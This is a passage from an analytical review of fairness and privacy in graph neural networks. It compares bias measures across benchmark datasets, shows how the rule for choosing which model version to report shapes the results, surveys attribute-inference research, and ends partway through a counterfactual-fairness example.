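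The case for parity is strongest when the labels are biased. Suppose a company's records rate 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as suitable for promotion. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has an opportunity gap of zero and a parity gap of 20 points. If the ratings are accurate, closing the parity gap would require wrong predictions. If managers wrongly marked down 20 suitable women, the discrimination shows up in the parity gap but not in the opportunity gap, and some of the predictions counted as errors in Zhao and Gordon's theorem would correct the records. The data are identical in both cases, so choosing between the measures requires evidence about how the labels were produced.

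One can also defend parity when the labels are accurate. Women may repay less often because of earlier discrimination in pay, and a lender that bases its decisions on repayment rates will help preserve the difference. But parity alone is a weak safeguard, because a lender can achieve it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

The opportunity gap is easier to justify as a fairness measure for the Credit dataset, whose label records whether people defaulted, than for Bail, whose label is a decision. A model that copied biased bail decisions perfectly would have an opportunity gap of zero. In the Pokec networks, the label is a user's field of work, and neither prediction is clearly better for the user. A gap there means that predictions differ by region, but whether anyone is worse off depends on how a company uses them.

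## How much unfairness does the graph add in experiments?

On the standard networks of real social ties, adding the graph changes a model's parity gap by about two percentage points or less, and doesn't always increase it. On graphs that researchers built from tables, the increases are much larger, up to 29 points, but they depend partly on how the researchers chose which version of each model to report.

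Qian and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training an MLP and a GCN on the same features and choosing the final version of each by the same rule. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over five runs for the networks of real ties.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | MLP | 65.18 ± 1.06 | 2.76 ± 0.72 | 1.90 ± 0.96 |
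| Pokec-z | GCN | 69.36 ± 0.21 | 4.76 ± 1.00 | 5.05 ± 1.11 |
| Pokec-n | MLP | 67.42 ± 0.36 | 6.57 ± 1.14 | 8.67 ± 0.97 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.15 ± 0.46 | 7.84 ± 0.76 | 11.64 ± 1.12 |
| NBA | MLP | 67.32 ± 0.56 | 4.00 ± 0.92 | 0.78 ± 0.44 |
| NBA | GCN | 72.02 ± 0.70 | 2.03 ± 0.86 | 3.32 ± 1.49 |

The GCN was more accurate and had a larger opportunity gap on all three networks. Randomness in training is unlikely to explain these differences. The parity gap changed less consistently. It rose clearly on Pokec-z and fell clearly on NBA, while the rise of 1.3 points on Pokec-n could be chance.

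The standard deviations mainly reflect variation between training runs, though, and a different set of test users could change the results. NBA has only 403 players, 27% of them from overseas. If the test set contains a quarter of the players, it includes about 27 from overseas. Changing the prediction for one of these 27 moves the parity gap by almost four points, about twice the two-point difference between the GCN and the MLP.

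Chance also affects the parity gap on Pokec. Suppose a test set has 2,000 users, 35% of them from the smaller region, and half of all predictions are positive. Even if the predictions were unrelated to region, the parity gap would average about two points. The MLP's gap on Pokec-z is not much larger, at 2.76 points.

### Why the Pokec gaps are small

Averaging over neighbours should make region easy to recover on Pokec, but region hardly helps to predict the label, field of work. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) lists a correlation of only 0.03 between the two in smaller samples of both networks. A model trained for accuracy gains little from using region, so Pokec is a weak test of what happens when an attribute that can be recovered from the network also predicts the label.

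The gap can still be large when the correlation is low. In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) trained a GCN to predict whether people in the YAGO knowledge base worked in politics and academia or in the arts. The graph connected people by relationships such as parent and child. By Sasaki's counts, the share in politics and academia differs by about two points between people from Western and non-Western countries, but the GCN's parity gap was 24 points. Sasaki did not train an MLP for comparison, so the gap could come from the other features, the relationships or both.

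Results for Pokec also depend on which version of the data researchers use. On the smaller samples, Sasaki's GCN had a parity gap of 7.9 points for Pokec-n and 7.1 for Pokec-z. On the full networks, the gaps were 2.6 and 6.3. The sensitive attribute can differ too. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) lists gender instead of region for both networks, and gender homophily on Pokec is close to chance.

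### How much of the benefit a fairer model keeps

Qian and colleagues also tested FairGNN, which trains a GNN to hide the sensitive attribute from a second network trained to predict it. On Pokec-z, its average accuracy was 65.97% ± 2.09 and its average parity gap was 2.41 ± 1.50, both close to those of the MLP, which ignores the graph. Using the graph made the GCN about four points more accurate than the MLP, but FairGNN kept less than one point of that gain.

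But FairGNN's results vary a lot. In a separate comparison of selection rules, Qian and colleagues report that FairGNN, using the same rule, reached 68.24% accuracy on Pokec-z with a parity gap of 0.84 points, which keeps most of the graph's benefit. On NBA, FairGNN kept nearly two thirds of the GCN's accuracy gain on average.

### Choosing which version of a model to report

A neural network changes with every pass through the training data, so researchers have to choose which version to report. They usually do this by comparing versions on a validation set, a group of people set aside for this purpose. Qian and colleagues applied three selection rules from earlier work to NIFTY, a method from Agarwal and colleagues that trains a GNN to give a person the same representation even if their recorded gender changes. The table shows the results on the German dataset. Its last column comes from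 a second comparison of NIFTY on the same dataset.

| Selection rule | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Parity gap, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest version above preset accuracy and AUC levels | 69.20 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.20 | 8.16 | 1.09 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.60 | 5.55 | 6.86 |

In the first comparison, changing only the rule raised the gap from 2.58 to 8.16 points without changing accuracy. In the second comparison, the rule that had produced the largest gap produced the smallest. This makes it hard to predict which method a given rule will favour. Qian and colleagues point out that the original NIFTY experiments used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for its rival, FairGNN.

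Selecting by AUC can fail completely. On NBA, this selected a version of FairGNN that ranked players well (an AUC of 79.8%) but gave none of them a positive prediction. Both gaps were therefore zero, and accuracy was 48%.

Qian and colleagues replaced these rules with one that considers only versions whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score on the validation set reach at least 90% to 95% of the best values, then picks the version with the smallest sum of parity and opportunity gaps. (The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds.) They applied this rule to both the MLP and the GCN, so their results show each model near its fairest. A company that selects only for accuracy may end up with a larger gap.

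Sasaki later confirmed that selection matters by testing combinations of eight training methods, four GNN designs and three stopping rules, then using Shapley values to divide the variation in results among these choices. The stopping rule accounted for 38% of the variation in the parity gap on Credit and Bail, 15% on the Pokec networks and 47% on graphs from knowledge bases. The GNN design accounted for less than 7% in each case.

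### Graphs made from tables

Agarwal and colleagues created the edges in German, Bail and Credit by comparing people's records. They calculated the Minkowski distance between them, a family of measures that includes ordinary straight-line distance, and turned it into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance).

Two people are connected if their similarity is at least 80% of the maximum in German, 60% in Bail and 70% in Credit. If the maximum were 0.5, for example, the cutoff would be 0.4 in German, which allows a distance of up to 1.5, and 0.3 in Bail, which allows up to 2.3. People have an average of 44 neighbours in German, 34 in Bail and 96 in Credit.

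Qian and colleagues found much larger differences between the models on these graphs than on real ties:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | MLP | 71.36 ± 1.35 | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 3.28 ± 3.16 |
| German | GCN | 71.52 ± 1.17 | 36.67 ± 11.62 | 28.78 ± 9.54 |
| Bail | MLP | 88.13 ± 0.62 | 0.76 ± 0.54 | 4.42 ± 0.33 |
| Bail | GCN | 84.49 ± 1.26 | 7.43 ± 0.91 | 4.31 ± 0.96 |
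| Credit | MLP | 76.91 ± 1.94 | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 1.78 ± 3.56 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.58 ± 0.84 | 11.47 ± 1.56 | 9.61 ± 1.63 |

They conclude that the MLP is much fairer and that the edges add no useful information, because the MLP is about as accurate or better without them. The conclusion about the edges is well supported, but the one about fairness is doubtful for Credit and German.

Over five runs on Credit, the MLP's parity gap averages 2.26 points, with a standard deviation of 4.51. Five numbers that cannot be negative have a standard deviation twice their average only if four of them are zero, so four runs had no gap and the fifth had one of about 11.3 points. The accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with this if the MLP gave everyone the more common label in four runs, which is right for 78% of people, and distinguished between people in the fifth, where it was right for about 73%. In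 that fifth run, its accuracy and parity gap were almost the same as the GCN's.

The selection rule allows this outcome. Giving everyone the same label produces no gap, and on Credit it also yields high accuracy and a high F1 score. The AUC requirement doesn't rule this out, because AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff.

A milder version of the problem affects German, where 70% of clients are good risks. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that the MLP labelled about 92% of clients as good risks, compared with about 72% for the GCN. With so few rejections, the MLP's parity gap could not exceed about 27 points even if every rejected client were a woman, because 69% of clients are men. In the masking experiment by Wang and colleagues, an MLP on German had a gap of 29 points, close to their GCN's 35. The graph therefore probably adds much less unfairness than the 29-point difference between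 the two models in the table.

German is also poor evidence about what happens after deletion, because its features still include gender, which both models could apparently use directly.

Bail is the clearest case of a GCN adding to the parity gap. The MLP does distinguish between people in this dataset, and it is more accurate and closer to parity than the GCN. But the two models' opportunity gaps are almost equal, and the true labels differ between the racial groups by about 7.5 points, so a perfect classifier would have nearly the same parity gap as the GCN. Stronger racial proxies probably don't explain the GCN's larger gap, because averaging over neighbours should make race harder to recover in Bail.

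How a GCN mixes each person's record with their neighbours' may matter more. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, GraphSAGE, which processes a person's own features separately, had a parity gap of 1.8 points on Bail, compared with 8.5 for the GCN. On German, the gap ranged from 15 to 42 points across five GNN designs.

The edges in these graphs come from the records, so they add no new facts about the people. This makes the graphs useful for studying message passing, because if a GCN produces a larger gap than a comparable MLP, the cause must be how it processes the records. A bank that connects similar clients to improve its predictions could have the same problem.

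These graphs cannot show what real social ties reveal, because their edges join people with similar records. Clients linked in German may never have heard of one another. The 80% gender homophily there reflects how closely clients' records resemble those of others of the same gender, not friendship. In Bail, Agarwal and colleagues linked people by demographics as well as criminal records, so some edges may directly reflect demographic similarity.

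### Later comparisons with tabular models

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared graph and tabular models on NBA, the two smaller Pokec samples, and graphs made from German and COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants. They tuned each model separately and chose the most accurate version with a validation parity gap below 20 points, if there was one. Averaged over the five datasets, the parity gap was 8.6 points for the GCN and 8.5 for the MLP. The standard deviations are 12.6 and 9.9, so the two models could still differ greatly on individual datasets, but the averages provide no evidence that the graph generally makes predictions less fair.

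A tabular model trained on reweighted data did better than either, with a parity gap of 5.2 points and an accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 66.4% for the GCN. The German results in this average are not directly comparable with earlier ones because Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used age as the sensitive attribute and linked each client to the ten most similar clients.

The benchmark *DHG-Bench* (2025) found a clearer difference on hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join more than two people. The MLP ranked best on both the parity and opportunity gaps, but worst on accuracy. On Credit, its gaps were smaller than those of the fairest hypergraph model. The MLP's behaviour on Credit in the 2024 results is a reason to check whether it gave almost everyone the same prediction here.

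New fairness methods are hard to judge when they aren't compared with an MLP. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports a parity gap on German 98.8% below a GCN's, and compares its method with seven other fairness methods. But the MLP in Qian and colleagues' experiments had a gap 80% below the GCN's, with no fairness training beyond the selection rule. Dropping the graph might therefore achieve much of the reported improvement.

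### Datasets designed to make the graph matter

Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets with graphs meant to improve accuracy but also increase bias. Two are entirely artificial, each with 5,000 people in four groups, one for each combination of sensitive attribute and label. For these, they set the probability of a tie for every pairing of groups.

In the first, Syn-1, the label is about equally common in both sensitive groups, but ties between people with the same label are more common in some groups than in others. Among people with a negative label, the GCN was right for 95% of one sensitive group and 79% of the other, compared with 82% and 77% for the MLP. So a graph can increase unfairness because neighbours are more informative for some people than for others, even if the graph doesn't make the sensitive attribute easier to recover.

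Three more datasets have the same records as German, Bail and Credit but different edges. To modify German, for instance, the researchers removed 4,000 edges between clients of the same gender with different credit labels, and added 2,500 between clients of the same gender with the same label. They used the true labels to decide which edges to change, so the GCN's accuracy was bound to increase.

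The last two datasets, Occupation and Sport, use real follow relationships on Twitter. Occupation is the dataset of computer scientists and psychologists from the first example. Sport contains 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the player's league as the label. The "Gap in true labels" column below, calculated from the group counts, shows the parity gap that a perfect classifier would have.

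| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP → GCN (%) | Gap in true labels | Parity gap, MLP → GCN | Opportunity gap, MLP → GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8 → 87.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 → 11.0 | 4.4 → 10.4 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0 → 79.0 | 11.7 | 10.5 → 22.0 | 7.6 → 24.1 |
| New German | 71.4 → 82.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 → 24.5 | 3.3 → 6.2 |
| New Bail | 88.1 → 92.2 | 7.5 | 0.8 → 10.0 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| New Credit | 76.9 → 82.6 | 5.6 | 2.3 → 16.9 | 1.8 → 24.3 |
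| Sport | 66.9 → 95.2 | 85.5 | 30.4 → 81.1 | 9.0 → 3.5 |
| Occupation | 78.6 → 81.7 | 33.5 | 21.4 → 25.2 | 13.1 → 16.0 |

The GCN was more accurate than the MLP and had a larger parity gap on all seven datasets. Because the researchers designed or chose the datasets to produce this pattern, the results show that a graph can add a lot of unfairness, but not how often it does. The MLP's figure for New Credit is the same misleading average as before, since changing the edges doesn't affect an MLP.

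The GCN exaggerated differences between the groups on the first five datasets, where its parity gap exceeded the difference in true labels, but not on Sport and Occupation, which have real ties. In Sport, the parity gap grew by 51 points because the GCN became much better at identifying each player's league, and most of the white players are in one league and most of the black players in the other. The opportunity gap fell from 9 points to 3.5, so the graph made the predictions fairer by that measure.

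### Are features or ties the larger source?

In *MAPPING*, Song and Palanisamy (2024) kept the model fixed and varied whether the features and the ties were biased, instead of comparing an MLP with a GCN. They generated 2,500 artificial people with two binary sensitive attributes and six other features. Biased features had different averages in different groups, while unbiased ones followed the same distribution for everyone. For biased ties, they divided people into blocks of 500 and 2,000, with almost no ties between the blocks. For unbiased ties, they gave people random positions and joined those who were close together.

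The experiments measured bias by the parity gap for each attribute and by distance correlation, which is zero only if there is no statistical dependence of any kind. The last column shows the distance correlation between the predictions and both attributes together, multiplied by 100.

| Features | Ties | Parity gap, attribute 1 | Parity gap, attribute 2 | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
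| Unbiased | Unbiased | 6.0 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Biased | Unbiased | 29.2 | 15.4 | 26.8 |
| Unbiased | Biased | 11.9 | 35.9 | 17.0 |
| Biased | Biased | 11.6 | 35.8 | 27.5 |

Biased features alone raised the distance correlation by 14.2 points, while biased ties alone raised it by 4.4. Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from features, with the graph as a complementary source. The parity gaps support this for attribute 1 but not for attribute 2, where biased ties raised the gap by 25 points and biased features by 5.

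The effects of biased features and biased ties also aren't additive. When the features were biased, switching from unbiased to biased ties reduced the gap for attribute 1 from 29 to 12 points. Removing bias from the ties alone could therefore make predictions less equal for one attribute and more equal for another.

The experiment also introduced much more bias through features than through ties. On one biased feature, the two groups' averages were 20 standard deviations apart, so that feature alone would reveal a person's group almost without error. Biased ties only raised homophily from 57% to 67% for attribute 1 and from 65% to 80% for attribute 2. Finding out which source matters more in general would require comparing features and ties that reveal the attribute equally well.

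## Does a trained model reveal more than the graph already does?

A trained model reveals little more to someone who already has the graph and knows how the sensitive attribute relates to its features and connections. It can reveal much more to someone with little data, especially if they can see the model's internal workings as well as its predictions.

Suppose a social network trains a GNN and lets advertisers query it. An advertiser correctly guesses Ana's gender, which she has withheld. If the guess relied on her friends' stated genders, which the advertiser could see anyway, shutting down the model would not protect her. To find out what the model contributed, researchers have to compare the guess with the best one the advertiser could have made without it.

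### Separating the data from the model

Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives an example of why this comparison matters. If 98% of construction workers are men, someone who guesses that every construction worker in an anonymised dataset is a man may be right 98% of the time, even though the dataset has revealed nothing about any particular worker.

A weak comparison can make a model look far more revealing than it is. Francis re-examines a 2014 study of a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. Access to the model seemed to improve guesses about a patient's hidden attribute by 22%, compared with guessing from the attribute's overall frequency. But the same method worked nearly as well on patients who weren't in the training data, and compared with the results for those patients, the improvement was only 3%.

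Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about *s*, gives a more exact way to separate the two sources. If θ stands for the weights a model has learned, then

I(s; X, A, θ) = I(s; X, A) + I(s; θ | X, A).

The first term on the right is data exposure, what the features and ties reveal on their own. The second is model exposure, what the weights add for someone who already has the features and ties. A GNN calculates its representations and predictions from *X*, *A* and θ, so they cannot reveal more than the sum of these two terms.

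The formula assumes that the outsider knows exactly how the attribute relates to features and ties in the population. Real outsiders must estimate this relationship from examples, and a model trained on thousands of people may provide part of that estimate. Much of the disagreement about model exposure stems from different assumptions about how much an outsider already knows.

Graphs complicate the comparison further. A common test checks whether guesses are better for people in the training data than for people outside it. Francis explains the underlying principle that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it, provided they are independent of the people who are. Ana is not independent of her friends, and leaving her out of the training data leaves their records in. The test could therefore count a correct guess about her as harmless when it came from her friends'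 records.

The exposure also depends on which ties someone supplies when querying the model. In *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, Khosla studied how well an outsider can tell whether a person was in the training data. Changing only the ties available at prediction time changed the same trained model's outputs and therefore the outsider's chances of success. A single test of a GNN may therefore miss exposure that appears when the model receives different ties.

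### What experiments on tables found

The clearest evidence separating what a model reveals from what its data already reveal comes from tabular data. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. An outsider who knew everything in the patients' records except ethnicity then tried to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from 10,000 patients in the training data. Without the model, this is ordinary imputation, the estimation of missing values. The outsider learns from other patients' complete records how ethnicity relates to the remaining columns.

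The table shows the percentage of the 100 chosen patients who were Hispanic, by the number of complete records the outsider had. Choosing at random would give 28%.

| Information available | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Records and the model's predictions | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Records and the model's internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

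With 5,000 records, access to the model made almost no difference. With 50 records, the outsider's own data were useless, but the model's internal values raised the success rate to 50%. The model's predictions helped much less, and in most experiments their contribution was within the margin of error.

Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the model reveals patterns in the population rather than facts about individual patients. Removing the most exposed patients from the training data and retraining the model did little to reduce the risk. They disagree with researchers who regard learning such patterns as ordinary science, because someone who learns a pattern from the model can use it to infer a particular person's ethnicity, whether or not that person was in the training data.

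Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that the usual comparison gives the outsider unrealistically good data. In an experiment on US census records, 52% of people in the training data had the hidden attribute. Two methods that used only the model's predictions were right about 70% of the time. Estimating the attribute without the model was less accurate whenever 10% or 20% of people in the outsider's data had it, even with 5,000 records. It was more accurate only when the outsider's data closely resembled the training data.

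Kabir and colleagues also found that the model exposed people more if they belonged to groups where the sensitive attribute was strongly correlated with the label. An outsider who can identify those groups can target them, so a modest overall success rate offers their members little reassurance.

Most of the prediction-based methods in these studies compare the model's responses to different possible values of the sensitive attribute, so they require a model that takes the attribute as an input. If a company deletes the attribute for everyone before training, these methods can't be used, although the model's internal values may still reveal the attribute through proxies.

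### Predictions from a graph model

*Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison on graphs. The researchers trained a two-layer GCN on each of several networks and hid an attribute of 100 nodes from the training data. An attacker who could query the model but not see inside it then tried to recover the hidden values.

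Without the model, the outsider filled in missing values at random or by spreading known values along ties, much like a repeated vote among friends. With the model, the outsider also used the model's confidence to decide which guesses to keep. The outsider knew nobody's sensitive attribute in one version of the experiment and half of the values in another.

For yes-or-no attributes, the model did not help an outsider who knew no sensitive values, and results were up to 4% better without it. When the outsider knew half the values, the model improved the method that spreads values along ties, by up to 21% on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers. The 21% figure is hard to interpret because it is described in the results section as the benefit of using the model, but in the conclusion as the benefit of knowing half the sensitive values.

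A bigger problem is what counts as a sensitive attribute. In Cora, it is whether a certain word appears in a paper. The values in PubMed, another citation network, also describe words in papers. Only two of the yes-or-no attributes were personal: age in Credit and gender in a Facebook network of about 4,000 users. The largest reported benefit of access to the model was therefore in inferring information about the words in papers.

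The sample was also small. With 100 people, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% is about 4.6 percentage points, and the ten repetitions didn't reduce it because they all used the same 100 people. A difference of 4% could easily be due to chance.

The baseline without the model may also have been too weak, since a method that used friends of friends might have recovered more from the ties alone, especially for gender. The model's contribution would then look even smaller. For yes-or-no attributes, access to the true network helped only on Facebook, perhaps because few of the 100 target nodes in the other networks had ties to one another.

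Olatunji and colleagues conclude that the model generally reveals nothing beyond what missing-value estimation does, but some of their results are exceptions. For numerical attributes, a method that queried the model had the lowest error on PubMed, and another did best on LastFM, a music network, when the outsider knew no sensitive values. The model also helped on the Texas hospital data when the training data and the targets came from different mixes of hospitals, and the best method then recovered up to 66% of the hidden values. This fits the results from tables, where a model is most useful to an outsider whose own data poorly represent the people it was trained on.

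### Why representations can reveal more

A yes-or-no prediction contains at most one bit of information, and the model is trained to make that bit match the label. A representation may hold a hundred or more numbers, which can preserve details of a person's features and neighbourhood that the final prediction omits. It can also save an outsider some work, because message passing has already combined information from many neighbours.

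*GraphTheft* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared how much a model's representations and its final predictions revealed about a hidden property in six networks, using representations of 128 numbers per node. The representations revealed more on five of the networks. On the Photo network, for instance, the AUC was 0.91 with representations and 0.82 with predictions, and on Computers it was 0.88 and 0.83. The researchers chose a property in each dataset to treat as sensitive, so the results are better evidence about how much detail each output preserves than about how well gender or age can be recovered.

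On the sixth network, Squirrel, the predictions did better than the representations, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.66. A GNN calculates its predictions from its representations, so the classifier in this experiment probably failed to find information that the representations contained.

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) tested representations of real people. The outsider had everyone's representations and the sensitive attributes of some users, and trained a classifier to predict those of the rest. The table gives the best F1 score for each of two methods of producing the representations.

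| Network | Hidden attribute | DeepWalk | Node2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 4,039 users | Gender, three categories | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| LastFM, 7,624 users | Location, 18 categories | 0.65 | 0.83 |

When the outsider's share of the known data rose from 30% to 50%, the LastFM score reached 0.86, while the Facebook score barely changed. As in the studies of friend lists, location was much easier to infer than gender. Duddu and colleagues do not report the score from always guessing the most common gender, so the gender score of 0.61 may be little better than chance. The location score of 0.83 is more convincing because there were 18 possible locations.

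But these results are not evidence that a GNN reveals more than the data does, because DeepWalk and Node2Vec are not GNNs. They build representations from random walks through the network, using only its ties. Anyone with the network could produce equivalent representations, so the model exposure in the formula above is zero. Duddu and colleagues define a privacy violation as learning something about a person that other models trained on similar data could not reveal, but their attribute experiment does not make that comparison.

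Representations can still expose people to someone who does not have the network. In a separate experiment, Duddu and colleagues used released representations to predict which nodes were connected. They were right 91% of the time on Cora and 93% on Citeseer, another citation network, but only 57% on PubMed, where chance was 50%. A company that shares representations but keeps its friendship data private may therefore still reveal much of that data.

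### Inference without the model

If the data are the main source of exposure, an outsider should be able to infer sensitive attributes without using the company's model. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) tests this with a method that learns from a separate graph in which people's sensitive attributes are known, then infers several attributes at once in a target graph where they are all missing. The outsider needs the target graph's ties and remaining features, but no access to any model trained on it.

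The experiments used the German, Credit, Pokec-n and Pokec-z datasets. In the easiest test, the labelled graph and the target graph were separate parts of the same dataset. The ranges below cover three GNN designs. "All correct" is the percentage of people for whom the method got every attribute right, and the next column shows the result of random guessing weighted by how common each value is.

| Dataset | Average AUC | All correct | All correct by random guessing | Average AUC with privacy protection |
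|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67–0.73 | 39–60% | 26% | 0.53 |
| Credit | 0.60–0.66 | 51–57% | 42% | 0.51 |
| Pokec-n | 0.71–0.77 | 47–57% | 22% | 0.66 |
| Pokec-z | 0.77–0.80 | 50–56% | 18% | 0.74 |

The data alone therefore reveal a substantial amount, especially on Pokec. Training a separate classifier for each attribute gave a similar or higher average AUC than predicting them together in most cases, though it usually got every attribute right for fewer people. People with many ties, and those whose neighbours shared their attributes, were generally the most exposed.

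The method depends heavily on having a suitable labelled graph. When it learned from Pokec-n and inferred attributes in Pokec-z, which covers a different province, the average AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. Separate classifiers did better, at 0.67 to 0.73. When it learned from Credit and inferred attributes in German, the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.54, barely better than chance, although Song and Palanisamy describe the method as effective even in this case.

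The last column of the table shows results after the target graph was replaced with an artificial one that satisfies node-level differential privacy, at the strongest of three levels of protection. Node-level differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one person, together with all their ties, hardly changes the probability of any published result.

Song and Palanisamy conclude that the protection failed. The Pokec results support this, since the AUC fell only slightly on one network and moderately on the other, but on Credit it fell almost to chance. They cite an F1 score of 79.5% on Credit as evidence of continued leakage, but a method can score that highly while barely distinguishing the groups if one is much larger than the other.

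The Pokec result is what one would expect if the exposure comes mainly from population patterns. Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the published graph, so it can still preserve the general tendency of friends to resemble each other. The method that produced the artificial graphs also does not specifically remove sensitive information from the features.

Song and Palanisamy also tried MAPPING, their earlier method for reducing bias in a graph before training. The average AUC stayed at about 0.80 on Pokec-z and 0.71 on Pokec-n.

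All four networks are homophilic, so the results may not carry over to networks where friends are no more alike than strangers. Only the Pokec results concern real social ties.

### Learning an attribute and acting on it

The trained model is probably a minor source of exposure. Querying a model rarely inferred attributes better than careful estimation from the data did, and on Pokec an outsider could infer them without access to any of the company's models. If a network and its users' features are public, limiting access to a model trained on them will do little to keep gender or region private.

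This argument is weaker when outsiders lack good data. The failure to transfer from Credit to German shows that a graph may not be enough without labelled examples from a similar population. A company's model has been trained on data from the right population, and on the hospital data its internal values made up for most of what the outsider was missing. No comparably clear experiment has measured this for personal attributes on a real social network.

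A model can also treat groups unequally without revealing anything new about their members. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 36% of women, as in the earlier example. Women are then 40% less likely than men to get a loan, but someone who sees only the decisions can guess an applicant's gender with a balanced accuracy of just 62%. Someone with the applicants' friend lists might do better without the model.

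The lender may learn nothing new either, because it already holds the data. But before it trained the model, someone would have had to guess each applicant's gender by studying their friends, and then act on the guess. A GNN trained for accuracy can do the equivalent for every applicant automatically, without anyone intending it.

Comparing a model with missing-value estimation is therefore the right way to test whether releasing the model harms privacy, but a poor way to test whether using it is fair. A company could show that its model reveals nothing outsiders couldn't already infer, even if the model's decisions depend heavily on gender.

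## Why is fairness harder on graphs than on tables?

Fairness on graphs differs from fairness on tables in degree, because graphs usually contain more proxies for sensitive attributes and message passing can change which features act as proxies. Tables contain proxies too, so their presence alone can't explain why fairness would be harder on graphs. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* that race can influence where people live, so a lender that deletes race but keeps postcodes may still treat racial groups differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to graph models taking the network's structure as an input as well as people's features. But any network can be written as a table with a yes-or-no column for each person someone might know, as LINK does.

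It is harder to say what fair treatment would be on a graph than on a table, and harder to check whether a model provides it. Graphs differ in kind from tables in two ways: a model's prediction about one person can depend directly on other people's records, and some models make predictions about pairs of people. The other difficulties also arise with tables, in a milder form. None of these difficulties has to produce larger gaps between groups, and on networks of real ties, using the graph usually changed the parity gap by only a point or two.

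### Other people's records

Suppose a lender's model uses one feature, months of part-time work in the past year, and averages it over each applicant and their friends. It approves anyone whose average is at most 4. Ana has three friends, and one of them, Ben, switches to part-time work for eight months.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 |
| Cleo | 6 | 6 |
| Dan | 6 | 6 |
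| Average | 3 | 5 |
| Decision on Ana | Approved | Rejected |

Ana's own record is the same in both columns, so an MLP's output for her would be the same in both. Correcting her record can't fix the problem, because it is already accurate. Deleting it would make things worse, because her friends' average is 6.7. If she had 20 friends, her own record would make up less than 5% of the average.

If more women than men work part-time, this model tends to reject people with many female friends, whatever their own gender. This can be completely absent from the parity gap. In a network without homophily, men and women have the same mix of friends on average, so the model rejects both at similar rates.

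In tables, other people's records also affect Ana's prediction because the model learned its weights from them, but one record among thousands barely changes those weights. In a graph, Ben's record can reverse the decision on Ana even if the weights never change. This is normal on graphs, but it happens with only some tabular methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar people for each prediction.

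Dependence also undermines the statistical tools that researchers use to study fairness. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* that fairness research typically assumes independent records, all drawn from the same distribution. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* why this matters for causal questions. In their model, a feature of person *i* is

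xᵢ = f(sᵢ, {sⱼ : j within k steps of i}, uᵢ),

where uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. In an ordinary table the middle term is missing, and the same causal mechanism applies to everyone. With the middle term, the mechanism depends on the ties around each person. If friends' influences add up, for example, changing every friend's group affects someone with 30 friends ten times as much as someone with three.

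The usual rules for calculating the effect of an intervention, known as do-calculus, can therefore give biased answers. Dai and colleagues prove that the rules work under two conditions. Decomposability requires that the neighbours' influence is first summarised, then combined with the person's own circumstances in the same way for everyone. Graph Independence restricts how the network can enter the causal diagram. People with the same pattern of surrounding ties and the same sensitive attributes in the same places then receive the same influence from their neighbours, so researchers can compare them.

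### What if Ana were a man?

A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction about a person would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Testing this requires deciding what else would have been different. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) gives an example from recruitment in which changing an applicant's gender could change their given name but would leave their education the same, because education directly affects job performance. Tables require such decisions too, but graphs require many more.

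Suppose Ana has no part-time work but has 20 friends, 16 of them women. Each woman worked part-time for six months and each man for two. The lender uses the same model as before, which is not given anyone's gender.

| What changes | Average | Decision on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | Rejected |
| Only Ana's gender | 5.0 | Rejected |
| Ana's gender and her friendships, so that 16 friends are men | 2.7 | Approved |
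| Everyone is a man, with men's typical hours and the same ties | 1.9 | Approved |

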